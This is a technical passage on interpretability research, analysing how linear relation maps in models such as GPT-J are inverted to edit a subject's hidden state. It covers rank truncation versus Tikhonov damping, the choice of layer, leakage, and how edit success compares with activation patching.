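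Hernandez and colleagues attribute the rise in success to the return of important singular values and the fall to the arrival of noisy ones. That is plausible, but each added direction also makes the edit longer, so success could fall because the edit has become too big, even if the new directions were accurate. Rescaling the edits at all ranks to the same length would distinguish between the two explanations and help settle how much magnification the edit needs.

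The rank and layer were chosen together for each relation by searching for the combination with the highest edit success. On GPT-J, the chosen ranks range from 17 to 243, and the median of 114 is under 3% of the 4,096 available directions.

| Relation | Distinct objects | Chosen rank |
|---|---|---|
| First name and gender | 2 | 17 |
| Occupation and gender | 2 | 34 |
| Country and capital | 24 | 68 |
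| Character trait and gender | 2 | 74 |
| Athlete and sport | 5 | 117 |
| Company and CEO | 287 | 173 |
| Musician and instrument | 6 | 198 |
| Person and father | 968 | 217 |
| Adjective and antonym | 95 | 243 |

The rank a relation needs is only loosely related to its number of possible answers. The two relations with the lowest ranks have only two objects each, but instruments need 198 directions for six objects, while capitals need 68 for twenty-four. If the object state depended only on the instrument, the differences between six instruments would span at most five dimensions, and an edit would never need more than five directions.

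This is probably because the SVD ranks directions by how strongly the object state responds to them, whether or not that response relates to instruments. The strongest directions may affect how formal the continuation sounds or whether a noun or an adjective comes next. The difference between "trumpet" and "guitar" would then be spread over many directions, including some far down the ranking that a low-rank pseudoinverse leaves out.

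Ranks this high are possible only because W comes from derivatives. A linear regression on eight pairs of states would give a matrix of rank eight or less.

Merullo and colleagues repeated the search on newer models, including OLMo-7B. They tried ranks over the whole range, with finer steps at the low end:

| Range of ranks | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 2 |
| 100 to 200 | 5 |
| 200 to 500 | 25 |
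| 500 to 1,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 to full size | 250 |

This makes roughly a hundred candidates per layer. Half of them are at or below rank 100, as are nearly 40% of the ranks chosen for GPT-J. Several of the GPT-J ranks, such as 17 and 243, fall between these steps, so Hernandez and colleagues presumably used a different grid or averaged the best rank over their 24 draws of examples. The decomposition only has to be computed once, but each candidate rank needs its own forward passes to test the edits, and these passes take up most of the search time.

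Merullo and colleagues can tune the rank and the slope factor independently because only the layer affects both scores, which simplifies the search. They fit a separate slope factor for each relation, instead of one per model, to avoid putting some relations at a disadvantage.

The examples in the library documentation use a fixed rank of 50 instead of searching for one. They invert a map from cities to their countries on the small version of GPT-2, whose states have 768 dimensions. A rank of 50 may be a reasonable starting point, but the spread of ranks on GPT-J suggests that no single rank suits every relation.

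### Damping as an alternative to truncation

Truncation is abrupt. At rank 198, the edit uses the 198th direction at full strength and ignores the 199th, even if their singular values are almost equal. Numerical analysts have met this problem in many other fields. *The Image Deblurring Problem* (2022), an introduction to recovering sharp images from blurred ones, describes the same difficulty. Blurring almost erases some patterns, and undoing it amplifies whatever noise the camera added to them. The singular values in such problems approach zero without a gap that would mark a natural place to stop.

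The standard alternative is Tikhonov regularization, which statisticians know as ridge regression. Instead of matching the wanted change exactly along some directions and ignoring the others, it looks for the edit that minimizes

|WΔs − (o′ − o)|² + λ²|Δs|²

The first term penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes long edits. The constant λ sets the balance between them. In terms of the SVD, the solution multiplies each term of the full inverse by a filter factor:

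φᵢ = σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ²)

When σᵢ is much larger than λ, the factor is close to 1 and the direction keeps its full strength. When σᵢ is much smaller, the factor is close to σᵢ²/λ² and the direction nearly vanishes. When the two are equal, the factor is one half. Truncation fits the same scheme with factors of 1 up to the k-th direction and 0 after it, so λ plays the part of k with a gradual cut-off. For the singular values in the worked example, the factors are:

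| Method | σ = 4 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rank 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Damping with λ = 0.1 | 99.9% | 99% | 1% |
| Damping with λ = 1 | 94% | 50% | 0.01% |

With λ = 0.1, the damped edit is (0.51, 1.04, 0.05), which is nearly the same as the rank-2 edit. If the true response in the third direction is 0.3, the output moves by 0.015 in that direction, compared with 1.5 without damping. With λ = 1, damping halves the second component, which a rank-1 edit would remove entirely.

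When the gap is as wide as the example's, between 1 and 0.01, the choice between truncation and damping hardly matters, though truncation has the advantage of leaving the reliable directions at full strength. Without a gap, damping avoids an arbitrary cutoff between neighbouring directions, but it slightly weakens the reliable ones and lets a little noise through. Damping would also shorten the edit. Hernandez and colleagues found that longer edits work better, so a damped version would probably need its own magnification factor.

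No published work appears to use damping for this edit. Hernandez et al. and Merullo et al. both truncate, and the inversion function in the library's examples takes only a rank. Comparing damping with truncation would take little extra computation, since anyone who has computed the SVD can replace the 1s and 0s with filter factors.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses a damped inverse to recover tensor product representations from a language model's hidden states. These representations encode a structure as a set of roles and the items that fill them. The matrix that projects them into the hidden state must be inverted, and it is also ill-conditioned. The method chooses λ by trying candidate values on batches of 128 hidden states and measuring how far the recovered representations are from the correct ones. A similar check could set k or λ for the edit,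 because the run on Cat Stevens supplies the true difference s′ − s. However, the setting that best recovers this difference might not produce the most successful edits.

The most similar method is the steering method in *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Steering means adding a vector to a hidden state to push a model's output towards some property, such as the past tense. *FishBack* derives this vector from a Jacobian between an intermediate state and the final one, as the Miles Davis edit does, and also has to invert an ill-conditioned matrix. It adds a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting, a form of Tikhonov damping, and adapts the damping strength to the size of the singular values.

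The low-rank pseudoinverse edit specifies a whole new object state, 4,096 numbers in GPT-J, and uses the shortest Δs that reaches as much of that state as possible. Wang and colleagues specify a single number, the change in a score for the concept. Among all the vectors that achieve this change, they choose the one that disturbs the model's predicted probabilities least. They argue that a vector's length is a poor measure of its effect on the output, because a short vector in a sensitive direction can alter the output more than a longer one elsewhere. The objection also applies to the low-rank pseudoinverse, since a slightly longer edit might change less about the rest of the prediction.

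They tested the method on three verb endings in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. To compare it with other methods, they adjusted each one to produce the same change in the concept, then measured how much the probabilities of unrelated words shifted. The method reduced this side effect by a median factor of 1.4 to 6.5 on GPT-2 Small, depending on the competing method, and 1.8 to 3.6 at early and middle layers of the two larger models. Measuring the size of an edit by its ordinary length, instead of by its effect on the output, made the median side effect 1.3 times as large on GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times on Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times on Qwen3-8B. These results support measuring an edit by its effect on the output. However, the experiments did not include a comparison of damping with truncation, and inflecting a verb is a simpler change than giving a musician another instrument.

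Wang and colleagues also move the hidden state in smaller steps, recomputing the direction at each new point. The edit to Miles Davis takes a single step, using an average of derivatives taken at other musicians. Smaller steps with fresh derivatives would follow the curvature of F more closely, but they would give up using one map for the whole relation, which is what the edit is meant to test. They would also require more computation. On the two larger models, Wang and colleagues keep the Jacobian fixed between steps and estimate the largest components of their matrix without forming it in full, which takes a few hundred partial forward passes per case.

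## Choosing the token position and layer

Hernandez and colleagues estimate W from states at the last token of the subject's name after one chosen layer ℓ, so an edit computed from W has to be applied at that token and layer. Changing the layer changes the subject state, so W and the edit have to be recomputed.

### How the edit enters the forward pass

For instruments on GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues chose layer 9 of 28. The edited run of the Miles Davis prompt then has four steps:

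1. Run all the tokens through layers 1 to 9 as usual.
2. At "Davis", replace s with s + Δs. Leave the states at all other tokens alone.
3. Run layers 10 to 28. In each of them, "plays" and "the" can read the changed state at "Davis" through attention.
4. Apply the decoder head to the final state at "the".

The state at "Miles" stays the same throughout, since it comes before "Davis". Where to edit depends on how the tokenizer splits the name. For Pietro Mennea, the edit belongs at the fragment "nea", not at "Men".

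The best position for a patch changes with depth. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* tests patches on prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", using replacement states from the same prompt about a linguist. In three language models, patching changed the answer only at the subject in early layers and only at the final token in late ones. According to *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), a successful patch at the subject implies either that later tokens have not yet taken in the information there or that the final token still reads it directly from that position.

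One could therefore edit "the" in a late layer instead of "Davis" in an early one, but this would reveal little about how the model gets from a musician to an instrument. By then the state at "the" is close to the object state, so the edit would more or less insert the answer directly.

### When the layer is too early

Before the first layer, the state at "Davis" is just that token's embedding. Full substitution at this point would turn "Miles Davis" into "Miles Stevens", and the layers that follow would try to retrieve facts about a person GPT-J presumably has no information on. The state needs information from the rest of the name before it can represent the musician.

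The relation map also has a harder job in early layers. If the model has not yet gathered the subject's facts, F includes the work of gathering them as well as the step from musician to instrument, and a linear map is less likely to approximate all of that. The trained maps in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* show how much the early layers add. For facts about people, their mean reciprocal rank was 0.44 on the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. (This score averages 1 for a right answer ranked first, 1/2 for one ranked second, and so on.)

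The subject may need processing only in the early layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the earliest layer after which a model can answer correctly without processing the subject further. They copied the subject's states after a given layer into all later layers and checked whether the model still answered correctly. On 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, this layer was on average about 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, though for some facts it was as late as 15 or 20.

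An early edit can still work because the later layers process the edited state. A country such as France is usually a single token, so its embedding already identifies it, and there is no earlier token, such as a first name, to conflict with the edit. This may be why Hernandez and colleagues used layers 1 to 3 for three of their four relations about countries.

### Leakage from earlier layers

Editing late has a different problem, which Hernandez and colleagues call leakage. If the edit changes the state at "Davis" after layer 9, there have already been nine layers in which attention could copy information from the original state to "plays" and "the". The edit does not remove that information from their states. Leakage gets worse with each layer the edit is delayed. After layer 28 no attention remains, so an edit at "Davis" cannot change the prediction, however accurate W is.

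Leakage also makes the edit longer than the true difference between the two subject states. The target o′ − o is the whole difference between the Miles Davis run and the Cat Stevens run, including the part that reached "the" before the edit. W covers only the routes still open after layer ℓ, so the edit computed by inverting W has to produce the whole difference through those routes.

The attention-blocking tests by Geva and colleagues suggest that attention reads the subject's information in the middle and upper layers, so an edit before the middle layers should be early enough. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeats the experiment with prompts in English and other languages and places this reading in layers 10 to 20. But blocking attention in a few layers at a time detects only the reads that the model cannot compensate for elsewhere, so it may miss smaller ones in the early layers.

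In a more direct test, Hochman and colleagues gave the early layers a wrong subject's states and every later layer the right subject's finished state. That finished state produces the right answer when the layers that built it are left intact. With the wrong subject in the early layers, Llama 3.1 8B failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen3 8B in 56%. When they instead kept the right subject in the early layers and put a wrong one in the later layers, both models lost the right answer over 99% of the time. So changing the subject partway through nearly always removes the old answer but brings in the new one only about half the time.

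These rates don't apply directly to the Miles Davis edit, because Hochman and colleagues replaced the states at all of the name's tokens and held the finished state fixed from layer to layer, whereas the edit changes one token once and then lets the model continue. But their results show that early reads matter in newer models. In about 15% of the computation paths they identified, later tokens needed correct information from the subject as early as the first layer. This surprised them because the model should not have computed the attribute by then.

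### Do late layers stop describing the subject?

Leakage explains why edits at late layers fail, but not why the relation map also gets worse there. For the prompt "plays the sport of", faithfulness on GPT-J is high from layer 7 to layer 17 and then drops steeply. Leakage can't cause this drop, because measuring faithfulness involves no edit.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late layers switch from describing the current word to predicting the next one. A hidden state has to do both, but near the end of the network only the prediction matters, so the model may erase information about the subject. At "Messi", for example, it would drop the information about his sport and prepare to predict "plays".

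They tested this by removing the words between subject and object:

| Prompt | Demonstration | Final line | Faithfulness in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the relation | Roger Federer plays the sport of tennis | Lionel Messi plays the sport of | Drops after about layer 17 |
| Without the relation | Roger Federer tennis | Lionel Messi | Keeps improving |

The result fits the hypothesis because the sport is the next word after "Messi" in the shorter prompt, so a state devoted to predicting the next word should still encode the sport.

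However, the two curves would probably look much the same without any switch. In the shorter prompt, the model predicts the sport from the state at "Messi", so the subject state and the object state are at the same token. The later the layer, the less computation is left between them, and after the last layer they are identical, so faithfulness has to approach 100%. In the longer prompt, attention has to move information about the sport from "Messi" to "of". Once this transfer is complete, changes at "Messi" no longer affect the object state, and the Jacobian shrinks towards zero. The map then predicts nearly the same sport for every athlete, even if the state at "Messi" still contains the right one.

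Other measurements suggest that the information stays at the last subject token. Geva and colleagues found that enrichment there continues into the late layers. The trained maps in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, which do not depend on whether later tokens still read the state, work best 50% to 80% of the way through newer models and get only slightly worse at the final layer. Neither result covers the sports relation in GPT-J, so the information could still be erased in that case. Training a map on GPT-J's late states would test this with fairly little compute.

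Changing the sport in the late layers comes too late to affect the prediction, whether those layers erase the sport or stop using it.

### Which layers work best on GPT-J

The search that set the rank for each relation also set the layer. Hernandez and colleagues list the chosen layer for 46 relations:

| Chosen layer | Number of relations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (before layer 1) | 2 | First name and gender; president and election year |
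| 1 to 3 | 6 | Country and language (1); country and capital (3) |
| 4 to 5 | 11 | Person and university (4); occupation and gender (4) |
| 6 to 8 | 21 | Athlete and sport (6); person and father (8) |
| 9 to 11 | 6 | Musician and instrument (9); verb and past tense (11) |

The median chosen layer is 6 and none is past 11, so all of them fall in the first 40% of the network. The exact layers are less reliable than the overall range. The search picked layer 3 for capitals and layer 10 for largest cities, although both relations use the same kind of subject and the edits succeed almost every time in both. Several layers probably work about equally well, and small differences determine which one the search picks. The two results at the embedding layer are each based on about ten test subjects, and it is unclear why a president's surname alone, before any processing, should be the best place to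 change an election year.

In the layer sweeps, edit success starts to fall at earlier layers than faithfulness does. For sports, the chosen layer is 6, just before layers 7 to 17, where the map is most faithful. Full substitution declines at about the same layers as the edit. Since full substitution doesn't use W, a poor estimate of W cannot be the main cause of the decline. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the decline may affect any method that changes a single state, and suggest leakage as the likely reason.

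This is why they choose the layer by edit success. A map taken from layer 15 may predict an athlete's sport very well, but inverting it has little effect if much of the information about the sport has already reached the final token. When they chose the layer by faithfulness instead, the correlation between faithfulness and edit success across relations fell from 0.84 to 0.74.

Merullo and colleagues follow the same rule on newer models. They measured both scores at each layer of OLMo-7B and used the layer with the best edit success, even when another layer had higher faithfulness, because using a separate map for each score would make little sense. They also trust edit success more in general, because a model early in training may give the same token for almost every subject. A map that always predicts that token would then be highly faithful without capturing anything about the relation.

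Later layers are reasonable for work that only reads the subject state. Rohweder and colleagues used faithfulness to choose among layers 5, 11, 14, 17, 20 and 23 of OLMo-3-7B. Four of these are deeper than any layer chosen for GPT-J, so their settings are a poor guide to where an edit would work on GPT-J.

Researchers can use full substitution to narrow the search when they move the edit to a new model. It requires no Jacobians, only one forward pass per layer for each pair of subjects. It shows at which layers changing a single state can work, and W is then worth estimating only at those layers. The Jacobians do not have to be computed separately for each layer, since a backward pass from the object state can return the derivatives for every earlier layer.

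### Editing every layer at once

If the trouble with a single edit is that later tokens have already read the original state, an obvious remedy is to edit every layer. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* takes this approach, using a fixed direction of length 1 for each object. To turn the trumpeter into a guitarist, the method subtracts the trumpet direction and adds the guitar direction at the last subject token in every layer l:

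Δs⁽ˡ⁾ = α|s⁽ˡ⁾|(v_guitar − v_trumpet)

Here |s⁽ˡ⁾| is the length of the subject state at that layer, so the edit scales with the state's length. The constant α is 0.05 for GPT-J and 0.075 for Llama 2 7B, the values that worked best in a search from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005. On GPT-J, each of the two directions is scaled to only 5% of the state's length because the changes add up across layers.

With this edit, "plays" and "the" attend to a changed state at "Davis" throughout the network, which removes most of the leakage. Some may remain because later tokens can also attend to "Miles", which the method does not edit.

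Keeping the additions small seems important. Hochman and colleagues also tried copying the right subject's finished state into every layer, but this still failed in 37% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B and 63% on Qwen3 8B. Early layers probably cannot properly use a state that later layers have already processed. Adding a small vector to each layer's own state disturbs the early layers less.

The choice of layer still matters because the directions come from a map at a single subject layer (14 for GPT-J and 17 for Llama 2 7B). In a sweep over layers 10 to 21 of Llama 2 7B, directions from earlier layers gave better edits, while classification of subjects improved with later layers, up to layer 19. Leakage is unlikely to explain this, since every version edited all the layers. Perhaps a map from a late layer captures only what affects the last few reads, so its directions are less effective at changing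 the earlier ones.

The success rates of this method are not comparable with those for single-layer edits, for several reasons:

- **Easier test:** an edit counts as successful if the target object becomes more probable than the original one. If GPT-J's top prediction for Miles Davis changes to "piano", the edit still passes as long as "guitar" is ahead of "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues require "guitar" to come first.
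- **Fewer relations:** the method needs several subjects per object, so the tests leave out one-to-one relations such as capitals, and 39 of the 47 relations remain.
- **Different vectors:** each object has one direction averaged over examples, whereas the single-layer edit depends on a particular pair such as Miles Davis and Cat Stevens.

A fair comparison would apply the same directions at one layer and at all layers and score both by the stricter test. A successful edit at layer 9 supports the claim that the map at that layer describes how GPT-J gets from musician to instrument. Even if the all-layer edit scored higher, it would be weaker evidence about the relation map, because it is much less clear which of the 28 small changes produced "guitar".

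## Measuring success against activation patching

Hernandez and colleagues count an edit as a success if the target object's first token becomes the model's top prediction:

argmax D(F(s + Δs, c)) = first token of the target object

D is the decoder head and F is the rest of the forward pass, run on the edited subject state. An edit passes if "guitar" outscores every other token in GPT-J's vocabulary. The edit success rate is the share of subject pairs that pass, which is 76% for musicians and their instruments on GPT-J. How good that is depends on how strict the test is and how well other ways of changing the subject state do.

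### A strict test and a looser one

The looser test used for edits at every layer only requires the target object to become more probable than the original one. Some invented probabilities for the Miles Davis prompt show the difference:

| After the edit | trumpet | guitar | piano | Strict test | Looser test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar wins | 5% | 60% | 10% | Pass | Pass |
| Piano wins | 5% | 30% | 40% | Fail | Pass |
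| Trumpet stays on top | 40% | 30% | 5% | Fail | Fail |

An edit that passes the strict test always passes the looser one, so the looser rate can only be equal or higher.

The two tests also score damage differently. Suppose an edit erased everything GPT-J has stored about Miles Davis and put nothing in its place. GPT-J would then fall back on a default instrument, say the piano. Over random pairs of the six instruments, the default would be the target one time in six, so the edit would pass the strict test about 17% of the time. It would pass the looser test whenever the default ranking put the target above the original, which is about half the time, or somewhat less if the original objects tend to be the common ones. A score of 50% on the looser test may therefore mean only that the edit erased something.

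It is not entirely clear which test produced the published rates. Hernandez and colleagues give the strict definition, but Merullo and colleagues attribute a "soft" score to the original work and contrast it with their own "hard" score, which counts only edits that put the target first. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* also describes the original measure in terms of the target's probability. The README for the experiment code from Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023) doesn't describe the scoring, so it doesn't resolve the conflict. The rates below meet the strict definition if the scoring code follows it, and are too high otherwise.

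Merullo and colleagues used both the hard and soft scores, along with several other measurements, to predict how often a word appeared in a model's training data. The hard score was the most useful feature. Shuffling its values reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while shuffling the faithfulness measures reduced it by about 5. The only strongly correlated features were the two versions of faithfulness, so the hard and soft scores evidently carry different information.

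Both tests check only the object. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues propose judging an intervention by its completeness (how thoroughly it transforms the property it targets) and its selectivity (how little it affects other properties). They find a trade-off between the two. An edit success rate gives some information about completeness but none about selectivity. For example, an edit that changed Miles Davis's predicted instrument to the guitar would count as a full success even if it also changed his predicted birthplace to London.

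### Full substitution as the benchmark

A failed edit has at least two possible causes. The relation map may be wrong, or changing one hidden state may not be enough to change the answer, no matter how well the new state is chosen. Full substitution helps distinguish these causes because it inserts Cat Stevens's own subject state without using W.

If full substitution succeeded for 80% of musicians, a better map could raise an edit success rate of 76% only slightly, but if full substitution always succeeded, errors in the map would account for the 24-point shortfall.

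Hernandez and colleagues call full substitution an oracle and treat it as an upper bound. A perfect map would reproduce Cat Stevens's state exactly, so an imperfect one should do worse.

This is a sensible benchmark but not a mathematical upper bound, because the edit could succeed on pairs for which full substitution fails. The edit leaves out the factor 1/β, so under the fitted map it goes well past Cat Stevens's state. If "plays" and "the" have already picked up some information about the trumpet, this overly strong push may outweigh it where an ordinary guitarist's state would not.

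On GPT-J, the edit's success rate closely follows that of full substitution. Hernandez and colleagues plotted both across layers for a selection of relations, and the two curves peak and dip at the same layers. They also compared the methods at the best layer and rank for each relation. They conclude that the edit matches full substitution, whose success rates they show in charts but not in a table.

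They take the match as evidence that the map can reliably recover s′. The test doesn't fully support this, because two states can produce the same next token without being alike, and the low-rank edit leaves most of the state's coordinates at Miles Davis's values. Measuring the distance between s + Δs and s′ would test the claim directly. Equal success rates also don't mean that the two methods succeed on the same pairs. If each succeeded on 76% of pairs, they could disagree on up to 48%.

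A graded score would show more than pass or fail. Let d be the token score of "guitar" minus that of "trumpet". The share of full substitution's effect that the edit achieves is then

(d after the edit − d before) / (d after full substitution − d before)

A value of 1 means that the edit moves the balance between the two instruments exactly as far as patching in Cat Stevens's own state does. A value of 0.9 would count as a near miss even if "trumpet" remained the top prediction. A value of 2 would mean that the edit overshot, which the success rate does not measure.

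### Inserting the answer itself

The edit might work only because the later layers copy whatever is stored at "Davis" to the end of the prompt. In that case, any vector that stood for the word "guitar" would work too. The edit would be a roundabout way of writing the answer into the prompt, and its success would not be evidence of how GPT-J gets from a musician to an instrument.

Hernandez and colleagues tested this by replacing the subject state with two other vectors:

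- **The object state o′.** This is the final-layer state from the Cat Stevens prompt, which the decoder head turns into "guitar".
- **The target's row of the decoder head.** The decoder head has one row of numbers for each token, and a token's score depends on the dot product of its row with the final state. The row for "guitar" is the plainest representation of that word at the output, with no trace of Cat Stevens or the prompt.

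Placing the object state at the subject tests whether a full prediction of "guitar" is enough to change the predicted attribute. The object state also contains whatever else GPT-J had computed by the end of that prompt, which the decoder row leaves out. If either vector worked as well as the edit, it would be hard to rule out the simpler explanation that adding information about "guitar" at the subject is enough.

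Both behave differently from the edit and full substitution, in the layer-by-layer comparison and at the best settings. This fits the idea that the middle layers extract an instrument from a description of a musician at "Davis", and that the inverse of W produces output in the format those layers need.

The two controls are weaker than they look, though. A final-layer state and a decoder row can differ greatly in length from a state after layer 9, and Hernandez and colleagues do not mention rescaling them. A vector of the wrong length may fail for that reason alone. Substituting either vector also erases everything else in the state at "Davis", whereas the edit adds Δs to the existing state. A closer control would scale the vector for "guitar" to the length of Δs and add it to Miles Davis's state.

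Another useful control would replace Δs with a random vector of the same length, to show how often an edit of that size changes the instrument to the target by chance. A third control would apply an edit taken from another trumpeter, which should leave the answer at "trumpet".

### Success rates on GPT-J

Hernandez and colleagues report a mean edit success rate of 81% on GPT-J, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across relations. The mean hides a lopsided distribution. Of the 46 relations with individual scores, 24 reach 90% or more and the median is 91%, while six relations fall below 50%. Averaging their scores within each category gives:

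| Category | Relations scored | Mean edit success | Mean faithfulness | Relations with edit success of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 72% | 48% | 9 |
| Commonsense | 8 | 88% | 64% | 5 |
| Linguistic | 6 | 92% | 78% | 4 |
| Bias | 6 | 98% | 83% | 6 |

Factual relations, the kind people most often want to edit, do worst and make up most of the dataset. The overall mean weights every relation equally, so the 24 pairs of countries and capitals count as much as the 994 pairs of people and their mothers. Weighting each relation by its number of pairs lowers the mean from 81% to about 66%. The 81% figure is closer to the chance of success for a relation picked at random, and the 66% figure is closer to the chance for a fact picked at random from the dataset before filtering for correct answers.

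The published error bars reflect only one source of uncertainty, the choice of examples used to estimate the map. The score for instruments is 76%, with a standard deviation of 4 points over 24 random draws of the eight example musicians. This doesn't measure how much the score would change if the full list of musicians were different, an uncertainty that is large for small relations. The capitals relation has only 24 countries, and eight are used to estimate the map, so its 99% score was measured on at most 16 countries.

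### GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-13B and later models

For GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, Hernandez and colleagues chart the scores by relation category but do not tabulate edit success for individual relations or give an overall mean. Across relations, edit success correlates with faithfulness at 0.85 on GPT-2 XL and 0.83 on LLaMA-13B, which is very similar to the correlation on GPT-J.

Faithfulness also tends to be high for the same relations in different models. The rank correlation is 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. The rankings for GPT-J and GPT-2 XL may be the most similar because those models are closest in design. These correlations are for prediction only, but faithfulness and edit success agree closely within each model, so edit success is probably also high for the same relations across models.

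The models' overall means would be hard to compare because the models do not answer the same facts correctly. In one count by Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-2 XL gave the right first token for none of the company CEOs and none of the mothers. Relations like these drop out of its average, and they are among the hardest on GPT-J.

Merullo and colleagues extended the measurements to the 2024 versions of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, using 24 of the factual relations. In the finished OLMo-7B, the edit success rate and the model's accuracy with five demonstrations are within 11% of each other on average. But at one point in training, edits to a food's country of origin succeeded 65% of the time, while the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly. Their wording suggests that their main score is the soft one, in which case these rates are not directly comparable with strict rates on GPT-J.

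The OLMo results show that the edit isn't specific to GPT-J, but they provide little evidence about the much larger models of 2026. Some later work on relation maps, including that of Christ and colleagues, focuses on how well the maps decode facts, and a decoding score doesn't show whether the edit works.

### How closely success follows faithfulness

Faithfulness tests the relation map by running it forwards, and edit success tests it by running it backwards. If both reflect how linear GPT-J's computation is, relations that score well on one should score well on the other. The correlation of 0.84 on GPT-J supports this, and it means the two scores share about 71% of their variation (0.84 squared). When the layer and rank are chosen for faithfulness instead, the correlation is 0.74 and the shared variation is about 55%.

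The lower figure is still substantial, so the choice of settings does not account for the whole relationship. But relations with only two or three possible objects are easier to predict and edit by luck, which could raise both scores even if the map had no connection to the model's internal computation. Comparing relations with similar numbers of objects would remove this effect.

Although edit success and faithfulness are highly correlated, edit success is higher for 44 of the 46 relations, and by an average of 22 percentage points across all 46. The two exceptions are comparative adjectives, where both scores are above 90%, and the constellations of stars. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that a map can be good enough for editing without capturing the whole computation. Edit success is therefore a poor substitute for faithfulness, even though it ranks the relations in nearly the same order.

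### Directions from other methods

Full substitution shows how much a perfect map could achieve. It doesn't show whether one needs derivatives to find a good edit, since there are simpler ways to find a vector that stands for "guitarist". *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* compares directions from four sources:

- **Inverted map, earlier object layer:** apply the low-rank inverse to object states from an intermediate layer, averaged over all tokens of the object.
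- **Inverted map, final object layer:** apply it to the final-layer state for the object's first token only, which is closest to the original edit.
- **Support vector machine:** train a linear classifier to separate the subject states of guitarists from those of other musicians, and use the direction it finds.
- **Averaging:** take the mean subject state of the guitarists.

The experiments edit every layer at once and use the looser test. The scores below are means over relations. Classification accuracy is the fraction of subject states for which the correct object's direction has the largest dot product with the state.

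| Source of the directions | Edit success, Llama 2 7B | Edit success, GPT-J | Classification, Llama 2 7B | Classification, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map, earlier object layer | 78% | 84% | 81% | 81% |
| Inverted map, final object layer | 78% | 86% | 74% | 78% |
| Support vector machine | 69% | 76% | 73% | 75% |
| Averaging | 55% | 56% | 70% | 73% |

Averaging is nearly as good as the support vector machine at recognizing guitarists but far worse at editing a subject so that the model predicts the guitar. Its edit success is not much above the 50% or so that erasing the subject's information would produce on this test. A mean of guitarists' states contains everything that guitarists in the training set have in common, such as being American or having been famous in the 1970s. These features help identify a guitarist, but adding them to Miles Davis's state does little to change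 the instrument the model predicts for him.

The support vector machine has a milder form of the same problem, because it is fitted to whatever separates the groups, whether or not GPT-J uses it. W comes from the derivatives of GPT-J's output, so its inverse favours directions that affect that output. This probably explains most of the inverted map's lead, which is 9 points on Llama 2 7B and 10 on GPT-J with the final object layer. Moving the object layer earlier improves classification but not editing, and on GPT-J it lowers edit success by 2 points.

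The inverted map with the earlier object layer produced significantly more successful edits than the support vector machine in all ten significance tests, one for each of five random splits on each model. These tests pool all subjects instead of averaging over relations, which lowers the scores considerably. On GPT-J, the inverted map scores 70% to 74% and the support vector machine 55% to 60%. As with the single-layer edit, larger relations are harder to edit.

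In the same experiments, estimating the map on Llama 2 7B from a single example gave 31% edit success when the example had the same object as the wanted direction, and 70% when it had a different object. This seems paradoxical at first, since one might expect a guitarist to be the best example for finding the guitar direction. The proposed explanation, which is only a guess, is a regularizing effect.

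The formula for the direction suggests another reason. With one example, the constant is b = o₁ − Ws₁, where s₁ and o₁ are that example's subject and object states. Before rescaling to length 1, the direction is then

W†(o_guitar − b) = W†(o_guitar − o₁) + W†Ws₁

where o_guitar is the average object state for guitarists. If the example is a guitarist, o_guitar and o₁ are nearly the same and the first term almost vanishes. What remains is the example's own subject state, restricted to the directions that the inverse keeps. This is close to averaging over a single guitarist. If the example is a trumpeter, the first term contains the contrast between guitar and trumpet. The edit from Miles Davis to Cat Stevens always has such a contrast, since it starts from o′ − o.

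The comparison shows that, under equal conditions, directions from the inverted map make better edits than directions from a classifier. It does not show how close 86% is to the best possible score, because none of the four methods replaces the subject state with a recorded one.

### First tokens that several objects share

First-token scoring can count an edit as successful even when it produces the wrong object. Of the 69 universities in the dataset, 29 have names that begin with "University", according to Rohweder and colleagues. If the two objects in a pair are distinct universities drawn at random, both will begin with that word about 17% of the time. An edit that does nothing would pass on these pairs unless the scoring excludes them. In another 25% of pairs, only the target begins with "University", and an edit would pass by producing any university whose name begins that way. The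 91% edit success for universities should therefore be discounted heavily.

Hernandez and colleagues counted the distinct first tokens in each relation to see how common the problem is. For GPT-J, the relations with the most overlap are:

| Relation | Distinct objects | Distinct first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Person and mother | 962 | 380 |
| Person and father | 968 | 400 |
| Person and university | 69 | 37 |
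| President and birth year | 15 | 9 |
| Company and CEO | 287 | 208 |

The worst case is LLaMA-13B, whose tokenizer splits numbers into digits. Every presidential birth year in the dataset begins with 1, so any edit that still produced a year would pass on that model. Hernandez and colleagues excluded the year relations from LLaMA-13B's average overlap and greyed them out in a chart of its scores.

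However, shared tokens cannot explain GPT-J's high average across all relations. Nine relations have fewer than 90 distinct first tokens per 100 objects. Excluding them raises mean edit success from 81% to 85%, because some of them have among the lowest scores. In most of the successful relations, the objects already differ at the first token.

First-token scoring can also be too strict. If the edited model continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "electric guitar", the edit would count as a failure even though it had changed his instrument to the guitar. Many adjectives have several good antonyms, but only one counts as the target.

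### Relations with few possible objects

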